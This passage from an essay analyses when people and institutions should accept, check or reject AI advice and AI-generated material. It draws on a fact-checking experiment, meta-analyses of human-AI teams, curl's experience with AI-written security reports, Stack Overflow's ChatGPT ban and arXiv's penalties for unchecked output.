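A biased rule does the same damage every time it applies. Suppose the taxpayer's chatbot is right 90 percent of the time, but after reading about a scandal she puts the figure at 70 percent and decides to ignore it. She then spends 50 minutes on each question, when accepting the chatbot's answers would lose her 30 on average. Over fifty questions, the extra 20 minutes add up to almost 17 hours. Judging each answer separately wouldn't remove the bias, because she would have the same exaggerated fear each time. She would do better to base the rule on a count of the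 chatbot's right and wrong answers than on the scandal.

### An experiment that tested rules against judgement

Two of the economists behind the radiology study have compared fixed rules with human judgement directly. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports an experiment that paid Americans on an online platform to decide whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. About 65 percent of the statements were true. In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and they could search the web before answering. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, and accuracy also raised their chance of winning $20.

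The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers calibrated its estimates by sorting the statements into 200 groups by raw score, then replacing each score with the share of true statements in its group.

Someone who follows an AI's probability estimate of x will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Agarwal and colleagues compared this with how often people were right when shown the same estimate. At 50 percent, following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, but people were right 62 percent of the time. When the estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, people did worse than if they had followed it. At 24 percent, for example, they were right about 73 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for following the AI.

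These results suggested letting the AI decide when its estimate is below 33 or above 69 percent, and giving the remaining statements to people, along with the estimate. In September 2024 the researchers tested this rule and four other policies on 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under each policy. They had specified the five policies beforehand in a registered plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024).

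The table compares the policies. The first column of figures comes from the first stage. Human time is an average over all statements, including those no person looked at.

| Policy | Accuracy expected | Accuracy in the test | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |
| People see the AI's estimate and decide | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People see a rough estimate (one of three values) and decide | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
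| Always follow the AI | 73.3% | No people needed | 0 |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |

Blanket rejection, in the top row, was the least accurate policy and the slowest. The rule in the bottom row was right six percentage points more often and took less than half the time. It was also 2.6 points more accurate than showing people every estimate and letting them decide, and 1.6 points more accurate than always following the AI. Showing people the estimates for the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could be chance, so the AI and the participants did about as well when they worked on separate statements and never communicated.

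The expected figures were all within 1.6 points of the test results. People without AI did better than expected, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also easier for them.

The experiment also indicates how much case-by-case judgement could have improved on the rule. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the most accurate way to combine each participant's answer with the AI's estimate, and found that it would be right 75.3 percent of the time, 0.4 points above the rule's result in the test. Even ideal exceptions to the rule, based on the information participants had reported, would have added almost nothing, so any time spent looking for them would have been hard to justify.

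### Why people did worse than the rule

A perfectly rational person who saw the AI's estimate would do at least as well as by following it, since she could always choose to follow it, so the rule's advantage comes from human mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants' main mistake was giving too much weight to their own information. They gave the AI's estimates nearly the right weight, so distrust of AI was not the main problem.

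Twenty-nine percent of the statements that participants rated as certainly false were true, and 16 percent of those they rated as certainly true were false. The researchers' model estimates that perfect use of both their own information and the AI would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have added 1.7 points, and correcting their neglect of the AI only 0.1. People also spent about 40 percent less time on statements that the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50 percent, but this barely reduced the quality of their information.

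So telling these participants that the AI deserved more trust would probably not have helped much. Radiologists may be different. Agarwal and colleagues report that the radiologists in the earlier research gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and slightly underweighted their own reading of the scan. They suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. If so, a rule that takes decisions away from people could help both groups, for different reasons.

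### The same rule with a better AI

GPT-4o is now an old model. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues replaced it with GPT-5.6 Sol and calculated how each policy would perform on 5,000 of the statements. Instead of running the experiment again, they assumed that people would respond to a given probability as they had in 2024, whichever model it came from.

| AI system | Always follow the AI | People see its estimate and decide | Best rule | Share left to people under the best rule |
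|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, letting people overrule the AI whenever they liked improved accuracy by 0.8 points. With GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, letting them do so reduced accuracy by 3.4 points, because many more of the answers they could overrule were right. The best rule still leaves about one statement in seven to people, but it is only about 0.4 points more accurate than the AI alone. An organisation that had to pay those people might reasonably decide to do without them.

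Blanket rejection of AI advice looks much worse than before. People without AI were right about 69 percent of the time, more than 17 points below GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. The true gap may be larger, because when the researchers examined 20 of the model's apparent errors, they attributed 12 to a wrong or ambiguous label in the database and only eight to the model.

This is still a favourable setting for rules. The statements were politically neutral, nearly all had a clear answer, and both kinds of error did equal harm. The participants were amateurs who, without AI, did only slightly better than someone who called every statement true. A specialist's judgement would add more in her own field.

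### Other experiments on combining people and AI

Results from other tasks depend heavily on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, most of which used AI of a kind that predates chatbots. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

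When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. In the first, people identified 81 percent of birds correctly on their own and 90 percent with the AI's help. In the second, which was spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 69 percent with help, so they would have done better to let the AI decide. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when the AI is wrong.

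The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. By 26 October 2026, the agents had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern is much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), so the average person with AI outperformed about 70 percent of those without it, if scores follow a bell curve. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

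That last comparison is somewhat unfair to the combination, because it uses hindsight. Someone choosing a policy often doesn't know whether she or the AI will do better. The relevant comparison for blanket rejection is with people alone, and in both analyses people did better with AI than without it. But experiments in which AI helps may be easier to publish, and in the 2026 analysis smaller experiments did report larger benefits.

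Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the task between them, as in the fact-checking rule. This finding was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. One possible reason for it is that people who work on the same case as an AI may count shared evidence twice, as the radiologists did. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this mistake in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* and show that whether AI helps or harms people who make it depends on how much their own information overlaps with the AI's.

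People and AI together can also do better than either alone if nobody has to decide whom to believe. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled the diagnoses of doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI models alone, because the two make different kinds of error. Pooling is also a fixed procedure, and it works only if someone collects the AI's diagnosis.

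### Rules nearly as simple as rejection

Most arguments for blanket distrust are arguments against judging answers by how they look. Users can avoid doing that with other simple rules too. Schauer describes legal rules that people follow unless a quick "peek" turns up a strong reason not to. A peek at how convincing an AI's answer sounds would be useless, but a user can instead look at the subject of her question, the AI's stated confidence, or whether she could undo a mistake.

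The table applies such rules to the taxpayer with the forty-minute check, whose own accuracy is 90 percent in every case. Her chatbot is right 80 percent of the time overall, and she loses an average of 300 minutes when it is wrong. For the rule by subject, suppose that half her questions are about federal taxes, where the chatbot is right 95 percent of the time, and half are about state taxes, where it is right 65 percent of the time. The rule by confidence uses the earlier example, in which the chatbot marks 60 percent of its answers as "sure" and is right on 95 percent of those. For the rule by reversibility, half of the chatbot's errors are easy to undo and she loses 50 minutes on each, while she loses 550 minutes on each of the others.

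| Rule | Average minutes per question |
|---|---|
| Accept everything | 60 |
| Check everything | 55 |
| Ignore everything | 50 |
| Accept if a mistake is easy to undo, otherwise check | 37 |
| Accept on federal taxes, otherwise ignore | 33 |
| Accept if the chatbot is "sure", otherwise ignore | 29 |

The order of the last three rows depends on invented numbers. The policies in those rows all beat the blanket policies because each one picks out advice that is worth accepting. If an error loses her 300 minutes on average, a class of advice is worth accepting when the chatbot is right more than 83 percent of the time within it. If the chatbot is right 80 percent of the time, the class is worth accepting when an error would lose her less than 200 minutes.

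When evidence shows that AI does badly on some subjects, the natural response is a rule against trusting it on those subjects. The user can apply the rule before she reads the answer, so a persuasive mistake won't lead her to abandon it. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) proposes choosing the AI's role according to the type of task and the relative ability of person and machine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that adding a person has repeatedly made results worse on decision tasks where AI is already stronger, unless the collaboration was carefully designed, so the arrangement that looks most cautious is not always the safest. A rule by subject also goes out of date when developers improve the model.

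A rule based on the AI's confidence has the best experimental support, but it depends on how well that confidence reflects accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident in the test described earlier, so a cut-off applied to its raw confidence estimates would accept far too many answers unchecked. Agarwal and colleagues point out that anyone with a set of past estimates and the right answers can recalibrate them. The taxpayer could do this roughly by checking a random sample of "sure" answers and counting how many are right. If 57 of 60 were right, the 95 percent confidence interval for their accuracy would start at about 86 percent, above the 83 percent she needs. She doesn't need fine distinctions in confidence, since participants in the fact-checking test did as well with three possible estimates as with the full range.

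If a user fears serious harm, it makes sense to base her rule on whether mistakes can be undone. This follows from Schauer's advice to count the harm of errors as well as their number. The rule depends on her situation and not on the AI, so it stays valid when a new model comes out. But it only works if she notices her mistakes in time, and people can be wrong about what they will be able to undo. It is also more useful for deciding when to check the AI's advice than when to ignore it. In the example, she should check the AI's answers to questions where mistakes are hard to undo, because ignoring those answers would take about ten minutes longer on average than checking them.

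### Where rejection still beats the alternatives

Blanket rejection remains the better rule when checking is slow and no simple feature separates good advice from bad. People who saw only names in the worst market that Erlei and colleagues set up were in this position. Blanket rejection is also reasonable when an adviser has a strong interest in misleading the user, since the adviser could learn which answers the user exempts from the rule and mislead her in those. Even then, rejecting advice only on subjects where the adviser stands to gain would often be enough.

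Some people may also need a rule without exceptions because they can't trust themselves to judge when an exception applies. A book chapter, also titled *Second-Order Decisions*, mentions the personal rule of never drinking alcohol before dinner, which saves a person from having to decide each day whether to make an exception. Schauer likewise thinks that a decision-maker can reasonably limit her own discretion if she fears she will underestimate her own errors. The same reasoning applies to someone who knows that she believes whatever a chatbot writes, at least for questions where she is more accurate than the chatbot. But she could also have software hide every answer below a confidence threshold, or ask the chatbot only about subjects she has exempted from the rule in advance.

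The most common obstacle to a rule based on the AI's stated confidence is probably a lack of data. A company that asks an AI thousands of similar questions can test such a rule within days. A taxpayer who asks five questions a year, and gets a "sure" answer to three of them, would need twenty years to collect sixty "sure" answers, and her chatbot would be replaced long before then. Unless somebody else publishes the error rates, she has to base her rule on the subject, the stakes and how long a check takes.

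## Institutions that refuse AI-generated material

A taxpayer chooses how many questions to ask a chatbot and can stop if the answers take too long to check. A court, journal or software project that accepts material from the public can't control how much people send. AI lets people produce this material with almost no effort, but somebody at the institution still has to read it.

Reviewing AI-generated material can cost far more than producing it. Stenberg (2026), the lead developer of the free software curl, quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security in the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them took $128,000 in engineers' time. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and $36 to review, or about 400 times as much. Contrast Security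 sells security tools and may have picked a striking case, but even a ratio of ten to one would let a few senders fill a reviewer's week.

### When reading is worthwhile

Let s be the share of submitted items that are valid, V the value of a valid one and c the cost of reviewing one item. Reviewing n items costs nc and brings in snV on average, so it is worthwhile only if

sV > c, or equivalently V > c/s.

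If one item in 25 is valid, reviewing is worthwhile only when a valid item is worth more than the work of 25 reviews. If 15.5 percent are valid, the threshold falls to about 6.5 reviews. At four hours per review, these thresholds are 100 hours and about 26 hours of work.

When submissions take less work to produce, s tends to fall, because people with little chance of being right start sending them. Suppose a project pays $500 for a valid report. Someone who needs 20 hours to prepare one, and values her time at $20 an hour, needs at least an 80 percent chance of being right to break even. If AI writes the report in ten minutes, a chance of less than 1 percent is enough.

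Whether a report is worth reviewing also depends on how many arrive. A team with a quiet week loses little by reading one more, but once reports fill the week, each one displaces more important work. A project can therefore reach the point where reading reports is no longer worthwhile, even though they are as good as before.

The condition does not depend on whether an AI wrote the item. A ban on AI material makes sense if AI items fail the condition while other items meet it, and if reviewers can tell them apart with much less effort than a review takes.

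### Curl and the false security reports

Curl transfers data over the internet and runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, with up to 30 billion installations by Stenberg's estimate. Anyone can report a security flaw in it. Stenberg (2026) recalls in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the project began paying for valid reports in April 2019 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one.

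According to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), the curl project was getting three or four reports a week by September 2025. Seven experienced maintainers assessed them. Each assessment took from hours to several days and usually involved more than one maintainer.

By then, AI had made it easy to write a false report that looked serious. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one that Stenberg showed at a conference. The report arrived in May 2025, claimed a "novel exploit" in how curl handles a web protocol, and included a demonstration and debugger output. The supposedly faulty function did not exist, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

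He estimated in the same talk that the share of reports describing a real security flaw had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30. His later writing puts the confirmation rate in 2024 at about 15 to 16 percent, which supports the first figure. The second is a spoken estimate and probably rough. If it is right, a valid report had to be worth the effort of 20 to 30 reviews to justify reading every report, up from about six.

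People were also finding real flaws with AI tools during the same months. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, counts six reports in one week, including two that were clearly AI junk and one that described a real problem. The project also had three confirmed flaws waiting for publication at the time, all found with AI tools, and it would have missed them if it had rejected all AI material.

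Stenberg tried several ways of keeping out the junk. He asked reporters on the submission form whether they had used AI, and people answered honestly for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. Banning the senders didn't work well, because they could open a new account the next day. Publicly shaming them helped a little. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports.

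Curl ended its reward for reports but never banned AI, and it still accepted good reports that people had made with AI's help. It also moved its reporting to GitHub, which makes the effect of ending the reward hard to isolate. In February, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the flow of reports had dropped substantially, but couldn't say whether this was because the money was gone or because senders hadn't found the new address. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, without the reward.

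Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that almost all of curl's incoming security reports used AI to some degree, that they were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and that the confirmation rate was back to 15 or 16 percent. If curl had banned AI material in January, by April it would have been refusing nearly all its security reports, even though they were as reliable as before the flood.

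Ending curl's reward may have driven away people who were gambling on a payout, but better AI is probably the main reason for the improvement. Developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, which curl's decision can't explain.

### Too many good reports

Better reports brought a different problem, the time needed to handle them. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that by late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his days on them, and his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. A false report is often quick to dismiss, but a good one takes longer because someone has to understand the flaw, judge how serious it is, fix it and write a public notice.

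The maintainers accepted no security reports in July, from AI users or anyone else. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) calls this blanket rejection possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested, caught up on other work and heard no complaints from paying customers. Stenberg admits that nobody yet knows whether attackers gained from the pause, and one quiet month is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

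A longer refusal could cause the project to miss serious flaws like one it fixed in October. In unusual conditions, that flaw let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. Curl rated the flaw's severity "high", a rating it had given only two others since 2021, and brought its next release forward to fix it. According to Stenberg, a researcher at Anthropic found the flaw with the company's new scanning service, which presumably uses its AI models.

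Such cases greatly affect the screening condition because V is an average. Suppose most valid reports are worth two reviews each, but one in 50 is worth 1,000. The average is then about 22, well above the 6.5 needed to justify reading at a 15.5 percent confirmation rate, even though a typical valid report is worth far less than 6.5. A reviewer who judges by the typical report will correctly conclude that on most days reading wastes her time, but she will miss that it is worthwhile on average.

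Reports reached about ten a day in the week before 24 October, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Two days later the project began handling flaws of low and medium severity in public, so that volunteers could help assess them. Previously only the reporter and the security team could see a report until they had dealt with it. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that handling flaws in public doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time. It does spread the work over more people, and the most serious flaws stay private.

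People kept urging Stenberg to ignore the "slop", meaning anything made with AI. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) replies that false security reports to curl have practically disappeared since the spring, and that every one of the hundreds of reports received in recent months involved AI. Ignoring a real flaw because an AI found it would leave curl's users exposed. He still objects to the length of the reports, which run to hundreds of lines, and says that AI is bad at telling an ordinary bug from a security flaw.

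A batch that arrived in November shows how much depends on that distinction. Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed security flaws in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts: five were security flaws, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not even bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. The confirmation rate is thus 11 percent if only security flaws count, and 91 percent if any real problem does. (The project had also begun to set a higher bar for minor flaws, so the 11 percent isn't strictly comparable with earlier rates.)

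If ordinary bugs are worth nothing, a security flaw has to be worth the effort of nine reviews to justify reading the batch. If an ordinary bug is worth half a review, the threshold falls to 5.4 reviews. Stenberg suspects that many of these bugs would never affect a real user, and he says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

### Stack Overflow's ban

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, temporarily banned posts written with ChatGPT in December 2022, days after the chatbot's release. The moderators' main reason, quoted in Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*, was that the average rate of correct answers was "too low" and the posts therefore did substantial harm. The Decoder's *Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT posts for incorrect content* explains that users had also posted thousands of these answers,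 and a knowledgeable person had to read each one in detail to find out whether it was right.

TechCabal's *Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT-generated code* (2022) reports that users whom moderators believed to have posted ChatGPT's answers faced sanctions even if the answers were correct. Banning correct answers is easier to defend on Stack Overflow than it would be at curl. Anyone who wants ChatGPT's answer can get it from ChatGPT in seconds, so a copy on the site adds little even when it is correct, whereas an unreported flaw in curl is worth knowing about whoever finds it. Stack Overflow also publishes answers before anyone has reviewed them, so readers may act on a wrong one, while a false report to curl wastes only the maintainers' time.

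The company soon left the decision about AI posts to the volunteers who run each of its sites. Stack Overflow's ban, announced as temporary, was still in force in 2025.

*Unraveling the Impact*, in the journal *Information Systems Research*, estimates the ban's effect using a method called difference-in-differences. This compares the change on Stack Overflow with the change over the same period on a similar forum that had no ban, the AskProgramming section of Reddit. For example, if average upvotes rose by 5 percent on Stack Overflow and fell by 5 percent on Reddit, the estimated effect would be a gain of ten percentage points. The assumption is that the two sites would have changed in the same way without the ban.

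After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex in their language and more positive in tone than those on Reddit, and they received more upvotes. The wording of questions did not noticeably change. People posted fewer questions and answers, and a supplementary analysis suggests that there were fewer first-time contributors. The researchers found supporting evidence in Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. They also ran an experiment in which 440 people responded to imagined scenarios, and found that contributors try harder to display their knowledge when a site restricts AI content.

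The higher vote counts don't show that the answers were more often correct. People may vote for an answer because it is long and sounds expert, and many never run the code. Contributors apparently responded to the ban by writing that kind of answer. The average can also rise just because people who get fewer votes leave. Suppose a site has 50 answers from newcomers, averaging one upvote each, and 50 from regulars, averaging three. If half the newcomers' answers disappear, the overall average rises from 2 to 2.3, although nobody has written a better answer. Measuring correctness would require testing the code or having experts grade a sample.

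The fall in activity may also have other causes. ChatGPT appeared only days before the ban and gave programmers another place to ask questions. The comparison with Reddit removes that effect only if ChatGPT drew people away from both sites equally. People who could no longer post AI answers on Stack Overflow may also have posted them on Reddit, which would make Stack Overflow look better by comparison.

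The ban can't be the main cause of Stack Overflow's long decline. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives 207,169 new questions in March 2014, the busiest month, and 109,120 in November 2022, so the monthly number had nearly halved before the ban. By September 2026 it had fallen to 969.

### Recognising AI material

A ban on AI-generated material works only as well as violations can be detected. In May 2023, Stack Exchange (2023), the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow, announced that none of the AI detectors it had studied worked as advertised on its posts, and called their rates of false detection "egregious".

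When most posts are written by people, most of the posts an AI detector flags can be human, just as most positive tests for a rare illness can be false. If one post in 20 comes from an AI, a detector that catches 80 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of human posts will flag more human posts than AI ones.

Stack Exchange considered moderators' own judgement no safer. It told them to stop suspending people based on guesses from writing style, because it could not confirm that the guesses were accurate. It said the new standard would have ruled out most suspensions so far, and reported internal evidence that suspensions might be turning away many legitimate contributors.

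IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023) describes a strike by a group of moderators who believed the company's guidance made it practically impossible to hold back AI content. The moderators and the company may both have been right, because a standard of proof strict enough to protect innocent users can be too strict to enforce a ban. The AI detectors from that time are now old, but the writing they would have to recognise has changed as well.

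Stenberg spots AI-generated reports by their excessive politeness, perfect English, capitalised titles and many bullet points. A report will show the same signs if a careful researcher finds the flaw herself and uses AI only to write it up in English.

When reviewers rely on people to admit that they used AI, a ban falls almost entirely on honest users. It turns away someone who checked her AI-assisted report and has little reason to hide how she made it, while someone who checked nothing can deny using AI. The reports that reviewers receive may therefore be worse on average than before the ban.

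### Punishing unchecked work

arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, avoids much of this difficulty with a narrower rule. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension. The penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers.

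Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reports that the server's chairman justified the rule by saying that authors are fully responsible for what they publish in their own names. Submissions to one journal have risen by 42 percent since ChatGPT's launch, which the article gives as a reason for urgency. The rule lets authors use AI as much as they like, provided they always check the result. Courts take a similar approach when they penalise lawyers for invented citations.

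The server can easily check for false references, and an honest author is unlikely to produce them by accident. They also give reason to doubt the rest of the paper, since an author who didn't check whether her sources exist probably didn't check much else. But the rule catches only very visible carelessness, and it misses an author who removes the false references but leaves a false result in place.

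The penalty works best when people can't easily escape it. A physicist who publishes under her own name can't easily get around losing a year of access to the main channel in her field, but a stranger who loses an account for sending curl a false report can create another in minutes.

### Deposits, limits and reputation

Other measures are also meant to discourage careless submissions, regardless of how people produced them. To compare these measures with a ban, suppose that 20 careful people each send a project one report, and half of these reports are valid. Another 20 people are careless and send four reports each, of which 2 percent are valid. Everyone uses AI, but only the careful people admit it.

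| Policy | Reports to review | Valid reports found | Reviews per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100 | 11.6 | 8.6 |
| Ban AI and rely on people to admit using it | 80 | 1.6 | 50 |
| Allow one report per person | 40 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| Charge $10 per report and pay $30 for a valid one | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Read only people who have been right before | 10 | 5 | 2 |

The ban does worst because it removes the careful senders. If reviewers could enforce it perfectly, they would have nothing to read. The deposit does well because careless senders lose $9.40 on average and stop, while careful senders gain $5. For the last row, I assume that half the careful senders, and none of the careless ones, have sent a valid report before.

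Deposits of real money are harder to set. In the comments under Brockmeier's article, a reader suggested charging $10 per report and paying $20 for a real bug. At curl's 2026 rates, a typical sender would lose an average of $6.90 per report if only security flaws earned the payment. Ordinary bugs made up about 43 percent of reports earlier in the year, and if they counted too, the sender would gain $1.70 per report. Whether people kept reporting would therefore depend on a small change in the definition of "valid". Some would refuse to pay anything because they report flaws as a favour, and others may have no convenient way to send the money.

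In October, Curl cut the number of proposed code changes each contributor can have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI. This makes people finish one piece of work before sending more, but it works poorly for people who send a lot of good work. The same limit on security reports would have delayed most of Anthropic's batch of 45, 41 of which described real problems.

Reputation has the opposite weakness, because it favours people the project already knows. Stenberg would like a reporting system that can limit how often people submit, require a minimum account age and consider reporters' conduct towards other projects. Each measure would make throwaway accounts less useful but would also delay a newcomer with an important first report. Reviewers can reduce this problem by reading reports from known senders first, then a random sample of the rest.

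Disclosure does little to keep AI-generated material out, as curl's form showed, but it can still help reviewers. A reporter who says which parts an AI wrote and which parts she tested herself tells them where to look first. But if reviewers treat her worse than someone who discloses nothing, she will soon stop disclosing.

An institution can also ask for evidence that is quick to check. For a software flaw, this might be a small program that triggers the problem, which reviewers can run before reading hundreds of lines of explanation. Writing that program used to be among the hardest parts of preparing a report, but Stenberg says AI now often produces good ones from a prompt or two. Running the program in an isolated environment would have exposed the false report of May 2025, because the crash it described never happened. It would have helped much less with the November batch, where most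 of the problems were real and the slow part was deciding whether they mattered.

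## How distrust can outlast its reasons

A policy on AI advice affects what people learn about the AI as well as what they do with its answers. If curl's maintainers had banned AI-assisted security reports in January, they would have had to learn from other projects that the reports had since improved.

### What each policy reveals

A person who rejects all of an AI's advice sees no results from it, so her opinion of the AI stays as it was when she began rejecting it. If she instead accepts everything unchecked, she learns only from mistakes that come to light on their own, such as a tax error that the IRS writes to her about. A first impression can therefore last whether it is good or bad. Mistaken rejection is harder to correct because it never leads to an unpleasant surprise, as too much trust eventually does.

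Suppose a taxpayer tries a chatbot on three questions and gives it up for good if it gets any of them wrong. If the chatbot is right 95 percent of the time, she has a 14 percent chance of abandoning it, and she won't find out afterwards that she was unlucky.

Researchers describe this as a choice between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means doing what looks best on current evidence, and exploration means accepting a worse result now to get information that improves later choices.

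The taxpayer who needs 40 minutes to check an answer does best to ignore a chatbot that is right 80 percent of the time. Ignoring it loses her an average of 50 minutes per question, compared with 55 if she checks. Now suppose her 80 percent estimate comes from thinking the chatbot is equally likely to be right 95 percent of the time or only 65 percent. For any single question, she should still ignore it. But if it is right 95 percent of the time, accepting its answers would lose her an average of only 15 minutes per question.

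She could check its next ten answers and rely on it from then on if she finds at most one error. This takes 5 extra minutes per question, or 50 in all. Since her checks catch nine in ten errors, she would accept the good chatbot 93 percent of the time and the bad one 13 percent of the time. Her average loss would fall from 50 to about 37 minutes per question, so she would recover the time spent on the trial after four more questions. If she has only five questions a year, though, the trial takes two years, and the developer will probably have replaced the chatbot by then.

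She can learn how reliable the chatbot is more easily by working out each answer herself, as she does now, and then comparing it with the chatbot's. When the two disagree, she has to find out which is wrong, but she never relies on the chatbot, and it can't sway her because she answers first. Blanket rejection in the strict sense rules out even this comparison.

### A supervisor who never finds out

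Sometimes a person sees plenty of an AI's advice and still can't learn how good it is. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models someone who supervises a machine through a long series of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. She tries to make the best choice for the patient in front of her, and updates her opinion of the machine when she sees whether it was right. She sees this only if she acts, because a biopsy shows whether the patient had cancer, but she gets no result for a patient she sends home.

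Suppose a doctor disagrees with an AI about 40 patients and follows her own judgement each time. Doing so can mislead her.

| Disagreement | Patients | Machine right | Does she find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine recommends a biopsy, doctor does none | 20 | 15 | No |
| Machine recommends none, doctor does a biopsy | 20 | 8 | Yes |
| All disagreements | 40 | 23 | |

The machine was right more often than she was overall, but it was right in only 8 of the 20 cases where she learned the result. She will conclude that she is better if she takes those cases as typical, but will remain unsure if she realises they may not be.

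De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that such a supervisor can hesitate forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely. She can also come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't, so the missing results can produce misplaced trust as well as misplaced distrust.

ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* explains that the work itself can cause a supervisor to keep overruling a machine, because it may prevent her from learning whether she or the machine decides better. People often attribute such overruling to a dislike of machines, but telling her to be more open-minded wouldn't supply the missing results. A hospital could supply some of them by following up patients who had no biopsy, since an undetected cancer usually becomes apparent later. The paper's model is least relevant where people see the results whatever they decide, as when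 a forecaster ignores an AI's prediction of rain but still finds out whether it rained.

### After a visible mistake

The best-known experiments on distrust after an error are in *Algorithm aversion* (2015). Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human.

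Later studies narrowed this result. Dietvorst and his colleagues reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with the original result, because participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake. The people who copied wrong answers about films from an AI hadn't seen its mistakes either.

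Losing trust after an error can be reasonable. If the taxpayer thinks her chatbot's accuracy is equally likely to be 95 or 65 percent, a wrong first answer lowers the chance that it is 95 percent from 50 to 12.5 percent. But if the chatbot has already given her twenty right answers, one error should hardly matter, since the odds are still about 280 to 1 that its accuracy is 95 percent. She would be mistaken to lose as much trust then as she would after a wrong first answer.

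### When people copy one another

Colleagues also influence how much people trust an AI. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who each faced 100 tasks in a row. They could solve each task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. They learned the truth about the AI only by verifying, while unchecked use gave them a weaker signal that made the AI look better than it was.

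In one version, seeing others accept the AI's answers unchecked made it more attractive to do the same. With a poor AI and hard tasks, people verified 29 percent of the time without this influence and 0.2 percent of the time when it was strongest. The influence nearly stopped people from collecting evidence about the AI, without giving them any better evidence.

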